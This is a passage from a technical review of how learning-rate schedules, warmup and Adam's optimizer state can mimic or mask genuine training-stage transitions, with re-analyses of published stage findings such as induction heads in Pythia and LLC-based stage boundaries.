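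In their main experiments, they trained Llama-type models with AdamW, using a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, 2,160 warmup steps and batches of about 0.5 million tokens. They fitted both laws to three runs, two of 24,000 steps with constant and cosine schedules and one of 16,000 steps with a single abrupt cut in the learning rate. They then tested the laws on runs of up to 72,000 steps, including some with WSD schedules.

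| Model size (weights) | Annealing law: mean / worst error | Multi-power law: mean / worst error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.14% / 0.47% | 0.12% / 0.40% |
| 100 million | 0.22% / 0.94% | 0.13% / 0.58% |
| 400 million | 0.25% / 1.00% | 0.19% / 0.70% |

These errors limit the conclusions that a residual (the measured loss minus the predicted one) can support. The law's worst error, 0.7 per cent, is about 0.02 at a loss of 2.8, while rerunning the smallest model with three random seeds changed its final loss by at most 0.0014. An unexplained drop of 0.01 would therefore be far above random variation but within the law's worst error. During a linear decay, the annealing law predicts a loss curve that bends the wrong way, and subtracting it would leave a bump that looks like a small stage. The multi-power law is also less accurate over long runs and at high peak learning rates.

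Even a crude correction helps. On the smallest model, a formula based only on the summed learning rate missed the measured loss by 0.038 on average. Adding a term proportional to the current reduction in the rate cut the error to 0.008, and the full law cut it to 0.004.

*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* derives a similar law for SGD on a linear model. In its discrete form, the excess loss after k steps is, up to constant factors,

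e(tₖ) + Σⱼ K(tₖ − tⱼ) ηⱼ²

where tₖ is the sum of the learning rates before step k and e is the error that noiseless training would leave. The *forgetting kernel* K gives the share of the noise from step j that remains. In a direction of curvature a this share shrinks as exp(−2a(tₖ − tⱼ)), which follows from the factor (1 − ηa)² in the derivation of thermal loss. Summing over a power-law range of curvatures makes K a power law, and integration by parts then leads to nearly the same formula as Luo and colleagues'. The same work fits this form to the loss curves of language models with 0.1 to 1 billion weights.

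A law fitted to one kind of data may not transfer to another. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) uses the annealing area with λ = 0.996 for models that learn from text and image captions. The benefit of annealing grew with model size for text loss but not for caption loss. Two losses from the same run can therefore drop by different amounts during the same decay, and each needs its own fit.

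All these laws estimate the schedule's total effect, which is broader than the effect of bouncing. If the model learns the same skill during every decay, the fitted coefficient of the annealing term includes the gain from that skill, and the gain won't show up in the residual. Measurements on a cooled branch don't separate out this gain either, but researchers can at least examine what the cooled network computes.

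### Learning rate as a covariate

The formulas predict only average loss. For LLC estimates and skill scores, researchers can include the learning rate and update size as covariates, estimating their influence statistically and removing it.

Bo Liu and colleagues proposed a score for how strongly a checkpoint amplifies small disturbances, based on how much a slight change in the weights alters AdamW's next update. They tested it on a language model with 77 million weights, trained for 5,000 steps. The validation loss fell from 5.48 to 3.92, while the score ranged from 1.12 at step 2,000 to 0.16 at step 4,000. A small change in the weights at step 2,000 led to almost completely different updates 200 steps later, but the same kind of change at step 4,000 made little difference. Someone comparing the two checkpoints could easily mistake them for different stages of training.

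The learning rate was also falling along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. The next table combines three runs with different random seeds. For each run, the researchers report one checkpoint with a high score and one with a low score. The learning rates are approximate and assume a short warmup.

| Checkpoint | Learning rate (share of peak) | Relative difference in updates after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
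| Step 1,500 | 81% | 0.957 |
| Step 2,000 | 69% | 0.960 |
| Step 3,500 | 29% | 0.236 |
| Step 4,000 | 19% | 0.039 |
| Step 5,000 (two runs) | 10% | 0.021 and 0.022 |

The difference follows the learning rate closely, even across runs. Over ten checkpoints of the first run, the final difference in updates had a correlation of 0.984 with the learning rate, 0.979 with the size of the updates, and only 0.640 with the proposed score. Bo Liu and colleagues acknowledge that measures of step size explain much of the response.

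The score did somewhat better at predicting how quickly the copies moved apart. Its correlation with that rate was 0.731, and 0.692 after controlling for learning rate and update size (p = 0.057). With ten checkpoints from a single run, this is suggestive at best. When the researchers predicted results for one seed from the other two, adding the score to simpler measures improved two of the four predictions and worsened the other two. None of these changes was statistically significant, but with three seeds the test could not have given a p-value below 0.25.

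They also compared checkpoints from different seeds at the same step, with nearly equal learning rates and similar losses. Across ten such pairs, the higher-scoring checkpoint's typical difference in updates was only 0.003 larger than the other's. In another control, they reduced all learning rates by 20 per cent, and the contrast between sensitive and stable checkpoints was still large (0.783 against 0.160). But this reduction leaves the ratio between early and late learning rates unchanged, so it does not rule out the schedule as the cause.

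Controlling for learning rate or update size cannot fully separate the schedule's effect from a change in the network's solution within one run. On a cosine schedule, the learning rate falls at every step after warmup, so it is almost interchangeable with training time. Controlling for it can also remove a real change of solution that the decay caused. Controlling for update size is riskier, because a network that changes its solution will also have different gradients, so the change in update size may result from the event under study. The constant phase of a WSD run avoids the first two problems, because the learning rate does not vary and so cannot account for differences between checkpoints. To study a change that occurs during the decay, researchers need runs in which the learning rate falls at different times.

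## Experiments that change the schedule or the optimizer

When the learning rate and the network change at the same time, a single run cannot show which of them caused a stage, but repeating part of the training with a different schedule often can. The method that uses the least compute is to load a checkpoint from shortly before the event, including the optimizer state, and train two copies on the same data in the same order, one with the original settings and the other with one setting changed. Early events need complete reruns because the warmup has already affected every checkpoint.

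### What each experiment predicts

The table covers three explanations for a sharp change in a curve: a smooth schedule effect (such as the fall in thermal loss during a decay, or a plateau caused by warmup), an instability (a catapult or an Adam spike), and a change of solution.

| Experiment | Smooth schedule effect | Instability | Change of solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the learning rate constant | The drop at the decay disappears | Can still occur | Still occurs, unless it needs small steps |
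| Start the decay earlier or later | The drop moves with the decay | An earlier decay may prevent it | Stays near the same summed learning rate, unless it needs small steps |
| Lengthen the warmup | Early bends move with the ramp | Weakens or disappears | Comes later, usually by less than the added steps |
| Lower the peak rate | A smaller drop at the same step | Comes later or disappears | Usually comes later, but sooner if noise was preventing it |
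| Enlarge the batch instead of decaying | A similar drop | Can still occur | Still occurs, even if it needs low noise |
| Raise the rate again afterwards | The loss returns to about its earlier level | A new spike may follow | The loss rises, but the new skill usually remains |
| Reset Adam's averages | A brief disturbance | The spike moves, or the plateau after it ends | Still occurs, at a slightly different step |
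| Lower β₂ or raise ε | Little change | Adam's own spikes shrink or disappear | Still occurs, perhaps later if ε is large |
| Change the optimizer | The drop at the decay remains | Spikes specific to Adam disappear | Usually still occurs, at a different step |

Some of these predictions overlap, so one experiment rarely distinguishes between the explanations. The three branches of LLM-jp-4 in effect started the learning-rate decay at different points in training, and test scores rose in each branch after its decay began, so the decay caused the rises. But the rises would have followed the same timing if the network had been learning a skill that it can learn only with small updates.

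Moving the decay also requires some care with timing. Wen and colleagues found that the decay's exact length mattered little as long as it took up about 10 per cent of training and did not begin shortly after a loss spike.

Increasing the batch size reduces gradient noise without lowering the learning rate η, so it can separate the effects of low noise from those of small steps. The variance σ² of the gradient noise is inversely proportional to the batch size. SGD's thermal loss is ησ²/4 per direction, so it falls tenfold if the batch is ten times larger or η is ten times smaller. For sign descent, which resembles Adam, the thermal loss is proportional to ησ, so matching a tenfold decay in η requires a batch 100 times larger. Matching the GPT-2 decay from 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ would require a batch 12 times larger under the SGD formula and 144 times larger under the sign-descent formula.

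If a skill appears when the batch size grows at a constant learning rate, lower noise was enough to produce it and smaller steps were unnecessary. Li, Wei and Ma reached this conclusion for their image patches by reducing artificial noise. A larger batch can also let sharpness rise, particularly with momentum, so sharpness needs to be tracked during the test.

### Why repeated seeds are not a control

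Runs with different random seeds start from different weights and see the data in a different order, but they follow the same schedule. If the decay begins at step 18,000 in every run, the loss will drop there in every run. Close agreement between seeds is therefore what we would expect if the schedule caused the event. Comparing seeds does show how much an event's timing varies by chance, which researchers need to know before they can judge whether a new schedule has moved it.

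A warmup experiment on a diffusion language model shows that agreement between seeds can be misleading. In *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion*, Müller, Gonon and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 170 million weights to fill in masked words in web text, then tested it on gaps such as "the … of". They measured support by whether the model preferred words that occur in that gap to equally common words that do not. They measured frequency in two ways, by whether the model picked the most common filler (top-1) and whether it ranked pairs of fillers correctly (pairwise). Each measure's transition time is the first checkpoint at which it has made 90 per cent of its largest gain.

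Müller and colleagues then added a warmup of 384 steps and repeated the run with one seed:

| Measure | Main schedule, mean of three seeds (range) | With 384-step warmup, one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 116.3M tokens (113.0M–122.9M) | 186.8M |
| Top-1 frequency | 234.3M (211.4M–255.6M) | 191.7M |
| Pairwise frequency | 247.4M (240.8M–255.6M) | 255.6M |

The warmup delayed the support transition by about 70 million tokens, far more than the transition's standard deviation of 5.7 million tokens across seeds. If the transition occurs at a fixed summed learning rate, and the original run started at its full learning rate, the delay should be half the warmup, or 192 steps. At 409,600 tokens per step, that is 79 million tokens, close to the measured delay. The delay also counts against the idea that the posterior changes phase after a fixed number of training samples, because the transition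 needed 60 per cent more samples with the warmup.

The frequency transitions did not follow the summed learning rate. The top-1 transition came earlier than in any of the original seeds, which may be chance or may result from how Müller and colleagues define a transition. In the original runs, top-1 accuracy rose from 0.362 to 0.464, so the threshold, set at 90 per cent of the rise, was about 0.454. A slower run that reached only 0.45 within the same number of tokens would have a threshold of 0.441 and might cross it sooner. A fixed accuracy threshold would avoid this problem.

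The three transitions kept their order, but the gap between support and top-1 frequency shrank from 118 million tokens to 5 million. The reported times are all multiples of about 4.9 million tokens, so these two transitions were apparently one checkpoint apart. With one seed, a gap that small is weak evidence that support still comes before top-1 frequency. The 69-million-token gap between support and pairwise frequency is better evidence that those two occur in order. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the margin between support and top-1 frequency depends on the schedule.

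### Sixteen schedules and a blind audit

*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) covers a much larger collection of runs. They trained 139 image classifiers and also analyzed public checkpoints of the Pythia language models. Sixteen of the runs tested different schedules, including linear, stepped and exponential decays, a cosine with warmup, and constant rates. Other runs switched the learning rate at epoch 25. In a blind audit of 12 more runs, the analysts did not know the training settings.

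Wang and colleagues measured how well recent weight changes predict the next ones. One measure, sign agreement, is the share of weights whose net movement over the next five epochs has the same direction as their latest movement, which would be 0.5 by chance. They compared this with the net distance the weights travelled divided by the length of their path, a ratio that is low when successive steps cancel. Across eight training conditions with different datasets, learning rates and schedules, the two had a correlation of 0.978. Sign agreement therefore mostly reflects how much the weights move back and forth, which the learning rate strongly affects.

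The paper gives no separate results for the 16 schedules or the blind audit, so we cannot yet attribute any stage to a schedule from these runs. The share of weight groups with a sign agreement above 0.7 fell from 18.4 per cent at epoch 5 to 0.9 per cent at epoch 40, while the cosine schedule lowered the learning rate from about 98 to 10 per cent of its peak. Wang and colleagues say they have not separated the schedule's effect from such trends.

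Their analysis of Pythia-70M also includes an abrupt change with a different kind of cause. Between steps 19,000 and 20,000, the number of attention weight groups that counted as unusually predictable fell from 51 to 3. The groups' median score hardly changed, from 0.9959 to 0.9952 on a scale where lower means more predictable. The count fell because the threshold for counting as unusual, which Wang and colleagues calculate by regrouping the weights at random, dropped from 0.9937 to 0.7201. The schedule has no break at this point. Checking the raw score before rerunning any training would have shown that the change came from the threshold.

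### Raising the learning rate again

Raising the learning rate after a decay tests whether the change reverses. For GPT-2-small, the fitted line between final loss and learning rate predicts that raising the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ back to 6 × 10⁻⁴ adds about 0.06 to the loss. The loss should rise faster than it fell, because the weights take about 1/(2aη) steps to adjust in a direction of curvature a, and this is fewer steps when the learning rate η is higher. If the loss rises by about 0.06 and a second decay removes the increase, thermal loss explains the cycle.

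Reheating may lower a skill score even if the network has kept the skill, because the added noise makes exact answers less likely. The second decay also helps distinguish this from a real loss of the skill. If the network kept the skill, the score should recover as soon as the noise falls, whereas relearning a lost skill may take much longer.

However, reversal does not rule out a Bayesian transition. A posterior that moved from the pentagon to the hexagon on cooling would move back on heating if it had time to cross. To distinguish this from thermal loss, researchers would have to check whether the internal structure changes abruptly near the same temperature in both directions. If the structure stays the same on reheating, the new solution may be better at both temperatures, or a barrier may be trapping the weights.

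When training is resumed, the earlier schedule affects the result. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which raising the learning rate after a full cosine decay hurt performance, and recovering it took a lot of compute. They saw no similar loss of performance after a short WSD decay, and conclude that the long period at low rates damages the model for further training. This period may instead let the weights settle in regions too sharp for the higher rate, in which case the drop in performance would be an instability.

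A test of reversibility that rewarms the learning rate should continue with the original data, because with new data a rise in loss after rewarming can reflect forgetting as well as noise. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) studies models that resume training on a different kind of text. Its fitted formula predicts that a higher peak rate lowers the loss on the new text faster but raises the loss on the old text. With longer training, the old-text loss may keep rising, recover partly, or end below its original value.

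### Resetting or swapping Adam's averages

Resetting the optimizer state while keeping the weights shows how much of the next change comes from the gradient averages Adam has stored. In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, Takahashi (2026) trained small networks to compress two signals into two numbers and then reconstruct both. Some networks learned to favour one signal because they received a cleaner version of it, and others did so because errors on it counted for more. By the end, both groups favoured it about equally.

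Takahashi then trained all the networks for ten updates under conditions that favoured the other signal. The preference reversed in 67.5 per cent of the first group and in none of the second. On a scale from −1 to 1, the first group's preference moved 0.1951 further than the second's on average. When Takahashi reset Adam before the ten updates, this difference fell to 0.0103. In a separate set of 40 seeds, swapping the averages of the squared gradient between the groups changed the difference from +0.1968 to −0.1265, while swapping the averages of the gradient had almost no effect. A rapid reversal that looks like a change in the solution can therefore depend on the optimizer state.

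After the reset, the difference between the groups grew to 0.0274 by update 50, so the weights also carried some effect of the earlier training. By update 500, the groups were nearly equal with or without a reset. Measuring only at update 10 would therefore lead to a different conclusion about how much Adam's state matters than measuring only at update 500.

Other work also finds that the two averages have different roles. In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023), resetting only the squared-gradient average helped a reinforcement-learning agent, resetting only the gradient average did not, and resetting both worked best. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) randomly skipped updates to one average while training a language model with 60 million weights. Skipping updates to the gradient average destabilized training far more than skipping updates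 to the squared-gradient average. The results are compatible, since a gradient average reset to zero recovers within about ten steps, but one that misses many updates keeps pointing in an outdated direction.

A reset can itself cause a spike. If the averages are reset to zero but Adam's step counter is not, Adam does not correct for the averages' small starting values. At Adam's usual settings, a weight with a constant gradient then moves by several times η per step. Resetting the counter as well keeps the movement at η, but even that is too far for a weight very close to its minimum.

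Resetting the optimizer state is a poor way to prevent a spike caused by a decaying squared-gradient average. Just before such a spike, the average is small but still larger than the current squared gradient, so a reset makes the steps longer. Loading a larger average from an earlier checkpoint should delay the spike. A reset is more useful on a plateau after a spike, when one huge gradient has inflated the average and shortened the steps. If training speeds up immediately after the reset, the optimizer state was causing the plateau. Repeating the reset at a checkpoint where training is stable shows how much the reset itself disturbs training.

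Changing β₂ is usually a cleaner test than raising ε, because raising ε can also slow learning. Changing the optimizer removes more candidate causes. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that small transformers learned a synthetic task abruptly after a long plateau with SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, as well as with Adam. This plateau therefore does not require Adam's averages, though SGD also has a stability limit.

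Optimizers also progress through training at different speeds, so comparing them at the same step can be misleading. Wang and colleagues compared them at the same training loss and still found that Adam's sign agreement was about 0.08 lower than SGD's over most of the range of losses they shared. Such a difference at equal loss does not by itself show that the networks found different solutions.

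### When a real transition follows the learning rate

An event that moves with the learning rate can still be a real change, because the learning rate also sets how fast the weights cross a barrier. In the double-well example of Ozgul and colleagues, halving η greatly lengthens the wait before the weights cross, but they still end up in a different well. If noise was preventing a real change, a lower rate can also make it come sooner, as it did with the image patches.

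Timing alone therefore cannot distinguish an event caused by the schedule from a change of solution. A better test compares what the network computes before and after the event under each schedule, measured on cooled branches. If the network moves from the same earlier solution to the same later one under every schedule, the solution changed and the schedule affected only when it changed. If the cooled measurements show no abrupt change at the event, the schedule or the optimizer probably produced it.

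If an event stays at the same step whatever the learning rate, the cause may still be a change in the data or an increase in batch size at that step, rather than a change of solution. Reordering the data or moving the batch-size increase would test this.

### Sampling the posterior at several sample sizes

None of these experiments can show that a training stage has a Bayesian counterpart, because the posterior odds between two phases do not depend on the path an optimizer takes. Loss and LLC estimates do not determine the odds either, since they leave out the constant terms of the free energy. The direct test is to sample the posterior at several dataset sizes and count how many samples fall in each phase.

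The sample sizes need to be close together near the transition. With the losses and prior term that Chen and colleagues state, the odds are 6 to 1 for the pentagon over the hexagon at n = 500, and 6 to 1 for the hexagon at n = 700. Sampling only at n = 1,000 would show that the hexagon is more probable there, but not that a transition had occurred.

Chen and colleagues also started 400 SGD runs from posterior samples drawn at n = 100. The runs plateaued at the losses of the known polygons. SGD and the posterior therefore share many phases, but they may move between those phases in a different order or at different sample sizes.

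Their model had 18 parameters. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) extends this kind of sampling to networks with two hidden layers of 16 units and 528 to 1,280 parameters, using 1,000 parallel chains. The method can scan for phase transitions and estimates the marginal likelihood, whose negative logarithm is the free energy.

A sampler can get trapped, just as SGD can. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) studies wide networks that learn to imitate a teacher network. As the dataset grows, their error stays flat, then drops suddenly when individual hidden units begin to match the teacher's. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) reports that, for some priors, the sampler found the matching solution only if it started near the teacher, even where that solution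 already dominated the posterior.

Chains should therefore start from both sides, for instance from checkpoints saved before and after the stage. If each chain stays in the phase where it started, the number of samples in each phase reflects the starting points and can't be used to estimate the phases' relative probability. Researchers would then need a separate free energy estimate for each phase.

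For larger networks, a check that takes less compute is to train complete runs on datasets of different sizes. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) does this with 8-layer transformers on synthetic sentences, using the same WSD recipe for every run. The final test loss fell in steps as the dataset grew, and the plateaus matched the theoretical values for networks that have learned only part of the sentence structure. Since each point comes from a separate run, a learning-rate decay partway through training cannot by itself create these steps. The schedule could still affect their height, because the analysis used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which may come from before the decay in some runs.

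*Attention Head Specialization* (2026) finds that attention patterns related to syntax emerge sharply in BERT as the dataset grows. It suggests checking whether training methods that reach comparable minima produce these patterns at the same dataset size. Agreement across several schedules would be good evidence that the threshold comes from the data and the model.

Trained networks still cannot replace posterior samples, because SGD can stay in the less probable phase, as it did with the pentagon. For language models, sampling the whole posterior is impractical. The SGLD chains used for LLC estimates stay near one checkpoint by design, so they cannot measure the relative probabilities of distant phases.

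## Published training stages re-read against their schedules

Hoogland and colleagues trained one transformer at a constant learning rate, with no warmup to create an early plateau and no decay to make the loss drop. They trained another at a rate that rose for half the run and then fell. They divided both runs into stages by the same rule, placing a boundary wherever the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) changed direction or levelled off.

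### A language model at a constant rate

The first transformer was a small language model with two layers of attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens, using AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001. The LLC curve gave boundaries at about 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps. Neither warmup nor decay can explain these boundaries, because the learning rate was constant.

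Measurements that do not involve the LLC support most of these stages. Around step 900, the model's predictions came closest to the frequencies of token pairs in the training data, within 0.3 nats (the unit of the loss) of the best possible score. Until then, removing token position information had made almost no difference to the loss. After that, removing it did affect the loss, and the model became much better at common sequences of three and four tokens.

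Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, the model formed *induction heads*, which continue a repeated passage by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. During the third and fourth stages, two first-layer heads came to attend to the previous token. During the fourth, two second-layer heads came to attend to the earlier occurrence, and the model's predictions late in a text improved relative to those early in it. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change after step 17,000. The first four stages appeared with all five random seeds, and the last stage split in two with three of them.

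The optimizer could still have influenced the first boundary, even though the learning rate was constant. With β₂ = 0.999, Adam's average of squared gradients retains the large gradients from the start of training for hundreds of steps. If the first ten gradients are ten times as large as all later ones, they make Adam's steps about 3.2 times shorter at step 100 and still 1.3 times shorter at step 900. This acts as an unscheduled warmup, and it would affect different networks at similar times. A one-layer version of the model also reached its best score on token pairs at step 900. A rerun with β₂ = 0.95 would show whether the boundary moves. Even if the boundary moved, the model would still have learned token pairs before longer sequences.

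The third stage is less well understood. The LLC estimate fell, and a bump in the loss followed. The one-layer model showed a similar fall and bump earlier in training. Instability could cause a bump at a constant learning rate, and measuring the preconditioned sharpness around step 6,500 would test this. The previous-token heads developed during this stage, but Hoogland and colleagues did not establish why the LLC estimate should fall as these heads developed.

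### A regression transformer at a rising and falling rate

The second transformer had 51,717 weights and learned linear regression. Each training sequence contained up to eight inputs with their noisy outputs. The rule connecting them differed between sequences, so the network had to infer it from the examples in its input, an ability called *in-context learning*. The optimizer was Adam without weight decay. Its learning rate rose linearly to 0.003 over 250,000 steps and fell linearly over the next 250,000.

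The boundaries came at about 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 steps. If the ramp began at PyTorch's default for this schedule, a twenty-fifth of the peak, the learning rate at these steps was 4, 19, 52 and 72 per cent of its peak. By default, PyTorch also lowers Adam's β₁ from 0.95 to 0.85 as the learning rate rises. The paper lists β₁ as 0.9, but if the default was active, Adam's stability limit would have gone from 78/η to 25/η, with η itself also changing.

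In the first stage, the network learned to predict nearly zero for every input, which is the best prediction without using the examples. In the second, it acquired in-context learning. In the third and fourth, it kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones. Meanwhile, many weights in the final normalization layer (which rescales the network's internal signals) shrank to zero, and the shrinkage later spread to earlier layers. The LLC estimate rose until about step 40,000 and then fell until about step 320,000. The stages were nearly identical across the five seeds, but all five runs used the same learning-rate schedule.

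The rising learning rate could have caused the first 210,000 steps of the fall in the LLC estimate, since a higher rate tends to lower the estimate, both by making the weights bounce more and by favouring flatter regions. But the estimate kept falling for another 70,000 steps after the rate peaked, when the direct effect of the declining rate should have been to raise it. None of the stage boundaries coincides with the peak, which is the only point where the schedule's slope changes abruptly.

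The bouncing itself probably had little effect on these estimates. With the inverse temperature that Hoogland and colleagues describe, an excess loss of 0.01 would lower the estimate by at most about 1.5, which is less than the standard deviation of about 4.2 across repeated estimates.

The curvature measurements also fit poorly with a simple schedule effect. The curvature began falling around step 20,000, while the LLC estimate was still rising. It turned upward around step 120,000, even though the learning rate kept rising for another 130,000 steps. If the rising rate had been forcing the network into flatter regions, the curvature should have kept falling. This evidence is not decisive, because with Adam the ordinary curvature can rise while the preconditioned sharpness stays at its limit.

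The learning rate could also have acted indirectly, through entropic drift. Under SGD, this drift progresses in line with the sum of the squared learning rates. By step 126,000 that sum had reached only about 7 per cent of its final value, and roughly three quarters of it accumulated during the fourth stage. Most of the affected weights in the final normalization layer had already shrunk during the third stage, which counts against this kind of drift as the main cause, although Adam can drift faster than the SGD formula predicts.

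Several of the paper's claims stand despite the schedule. The network learned the context-free prediction before it learned in context, and some of its weights shrank to zero, which does not depend on how the LLC is estimated. Hoogland and colleagues also trained related networks at a different peak learning rate, 0.01, and these too first approached a prediction that ignored the examples. The comparison is imperfect, because these networks also had different training tasks and lacked one of the usual weight matrices.

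It is still unclear whether or when the normalization weights would have shrunk at a constant learning rate, and how much of the fall in the LLC estimate reflects a simpler solution. Hoogland and colleagues do not make a causal claim. Their explanation requires the weights to reach exactly zero in the limit of unlimited data, because a small but nonzero weight does not lower the true LLC.

### How the boundaries depend on the analysis

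Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve and calculated its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step. They placed a boundary where the slope was zero, or where its absolute value reached a local minimum below a chosen tolerance. They acknowledge that the result depends on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether the slope uses steps or their logarithm.

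These choices matter less at turning points than at plateaus. The two slopes are related by

dλ̂/d(log t) = t · dλ̂/dt

so they are zero at the same steps. A maximum remains a maximum on either axis, and also when plotted against the summed learning rate. A slow warmup can stretch a curve but cannot turn a rise into a fall. The regression network's boundary at 40,000 steps is a maximum of this kind.

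At 126,000 steps, by contrast, the estimate was falling both before and after the boundary, so this division depends on the tolerance. Because of the factor t, the same change per step also produces a slope 126 times steeper at step 126,000 than at step 1,000. A late plateau that counts as a boundary when measured in steps may therefore be too steep to count as one in logarithmic time.

Smoothing can shift turning points or remove small ones. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from possible further stage divisions in the language model after step 17,000 because the estimates there were too noisy.

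### Induction heads during Pythia's warmup

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested five suites of the public Pythia language models, with 70 to 410 million weights, for induction heads. The test measured how much better each model predicted a random sequence the second time it appeared. The advantage was 0.022 nats at 1.07 billion training tokens and 9.7 nats at the next public checkpoint, at 2.1 billion. Heads that attend to the previous token had already formed by the earlier checkpoint.

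Pythia's batches contain 2,097,152 tokens, so these two checkpoints are steps 512 and 1,000. Both fall within the 1,430-step warmup, when the learning rate rose linearly, reaching 36 per cent of its peak at the first checkpoint and 70 per cent at the second. The change happened between these checkpoints in all five suites, but its timing could have differed among them by hundreds of steps.

The window between steps 512 and 1,000 is too wide to rule out an effect of the learning rate. The number of tokens doubled between these two checkpoints, but the summed learning rate grew nearly fourfold, from the equivalent of 92 steps at the peak rate to 350. Pythia's peak rates range from 0.0003 for the 410-million-weight model to 0.001 for the smallest. If induction heads needed the same summed learning rate in every model, the steps at which they appeared would differ by a factor of only about 1.8,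 and that range would just fit inside the window.

A linear ramp doesn't change slope at these steps and cannot create a copying ability by itself. Copying also has to help predict the training data. Howe showed this with small two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language. Thirty were trained on text with repeated passages, and all formed induction heads between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Ten others were trained on the same language without the repetition, and none formed them. Five one-layer networks also failed to form them, as theory predicts.

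Howe measured the interval between the appearance of previous-token heads and the appearance of induction. Halving the learning rate made this interval 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, previous-token heads appeared after a fairly constant share of the time to induction, typically 84 per cent, so induction itself must have taken roughly twice as long to appear in both experiments.

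Neither the number of tokens seen nor the summed learning rate can explain both results on its own. Halving the learning rate would not affect the timing if only tokens mattered, nor would halving the batch if only the summed learning rate did. Howe hypothesizes that different patterns in the data compete for the network's learning.

The language model of Hoogland and colleagues can be roughly compared with Pythia. Its batches contained 102,400 tokens, so its induction heads formed between 0.87 and 1.74 billion tokens. This range overlaps with Pythia's 1.07 to 2.1 billion, although Pythia's batches were 20 times as large and its learning rate was still warming up. The step counts for the two stages differ by a factor of about 17. The two runs therefore align much better when measured in tokens than in steps or summed learning rates.

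The agreement could be a coincidence, because the models also differed in architecture and tokenization. It also does not extend to every model. In the first generation of OLMo, another openly documented family, Howe found that copying crossed the chosen threshold only between 8 and 12 billion tokens.

Data and batch size seem to affect when Pythia's induction heads form more than warmup does, but the warmup probably delays them. Doubling the warmup to 2,860 steps would test this. If the timing depends on the summed learning rate, the heads should form between steps 724 and 1,414. If it depends on the number of tokens seen, they should still form between steps 512 and 1,000. Because these ranges overlap, the test would need checkpoints every few dozen steps.

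Pythia's smallest model later lost part of this ability. Its score for attending to the earlier occurrence had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, at about step 32,000. Warmup had ended long before then, so this later stage may need a different explanation.

### Stages that depend on the task

Changing the task while keeping the optimizer settings fixed can also test a schedule indirectly. If the stages change, the optimizer settings alone do not determine them.

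In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers. They used Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 and did not describe a schedule. During the first hundred or so steps, the loss fell steeply and the LLC estimate rose. At first both heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Later they divided the numbers between them, which lowered both the loss and the LLC estimate.

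Without weight decay, the heads still divided the numbers, though less cleanly, and the LLC estimate still fell, between steps 1,985 and 10,066. In a transformer with one head, which could not divide the numbers between heads, the estimate fell only slightly. These controls favour a real simplification over a general effect of the optimizer. When Urdshals and Urdshals removed the normalization layers, the estimate peaked only after about 18,000 steps, so the architecture strongly affected the timing.

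The training data determined which solution the network reached. Urdshals and Urdshals kept the average gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists at about 5 and changed the variance of the gaps. When the variance was below about 7, one head did nearly all the sorting. Between 7.6 and 10.5, one head copied numbers and the other partly counteracted it, an arrangement called *copy-suppression*. Above that, the heads split the numbers between them.

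A network that had divided the numbers switched to copy-suppression after further training on lists with smaller, more uniform gaps. The reverse switch did not occur. Urdshals and Urdshals attribute this partly to the lower LLC of copy-suppression, but the comparison is weak because they estimated the two LLCs on different data and with different spring strengths. They tested three random seeds for the main network and identified its stages partly by eye.

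Elliott and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant, at 5 × 10⁻⁵ with Adam, in their experiments with an agent that searches a grid for cheese. They identified the phases from the agent's choices rather than from the LLC curve. In the first phase, the agent moved randomly. In the second, it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese where possible. In the third, it went straight to the cheese. The LLC estimates for these phases averaged 28, 126 and 329 across 25 seeds.

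They also varied how often the cheese appeared at a random place instead of the corner, and how strongly the reward shrank with each extra move. The transition from the first phase to the second took about

−180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ)

training steps, where α is the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and γ is the factor by which each move reduces the reward. For α = 0.4, raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 delays the transition from about 600 to 1,600 steps, with no change in the learning rate. At some settings the agent skipped the second phase entirely. A schedule cannot explain these differences.

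The noise in training still changed as the agent learned. For a choice between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, part of the gradient noise is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 when the agent picks one action 99 per cent of the time. This part of the noise therefore shrinks as the agent becomes more certain, even at a constant learning rate. That could raise the LLC estimate somewhat at each transition, but it cannot explain the estimate's fall within the third phase. That fall shows that the estimate can decline for a long time without a change in the learning rate.

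### Schedules and controls compared

The table gives the verdict for each run. "Change of behaviour" means the researchers measured a difference in predictions or actions, separately from the LLC.

| Run | Schedule and optimizer | Stage times | Controls | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer language model | Constant 0.001, AdamW | Boundaries at 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps | Five seeds, one-layer model | Change of behaviour in most stages. Warmup and decay ruled out, Adam's averages not tested |
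| Regression transformer | Linear rise to 0.003 over 250,000 steps, then linear fall, Adam | Boundaries at 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 steps | Five seeds, curvature, related networks at a higher peak rate | Change of behaviour in the first four stages. Timing and cause of the LLC decline unresolved |
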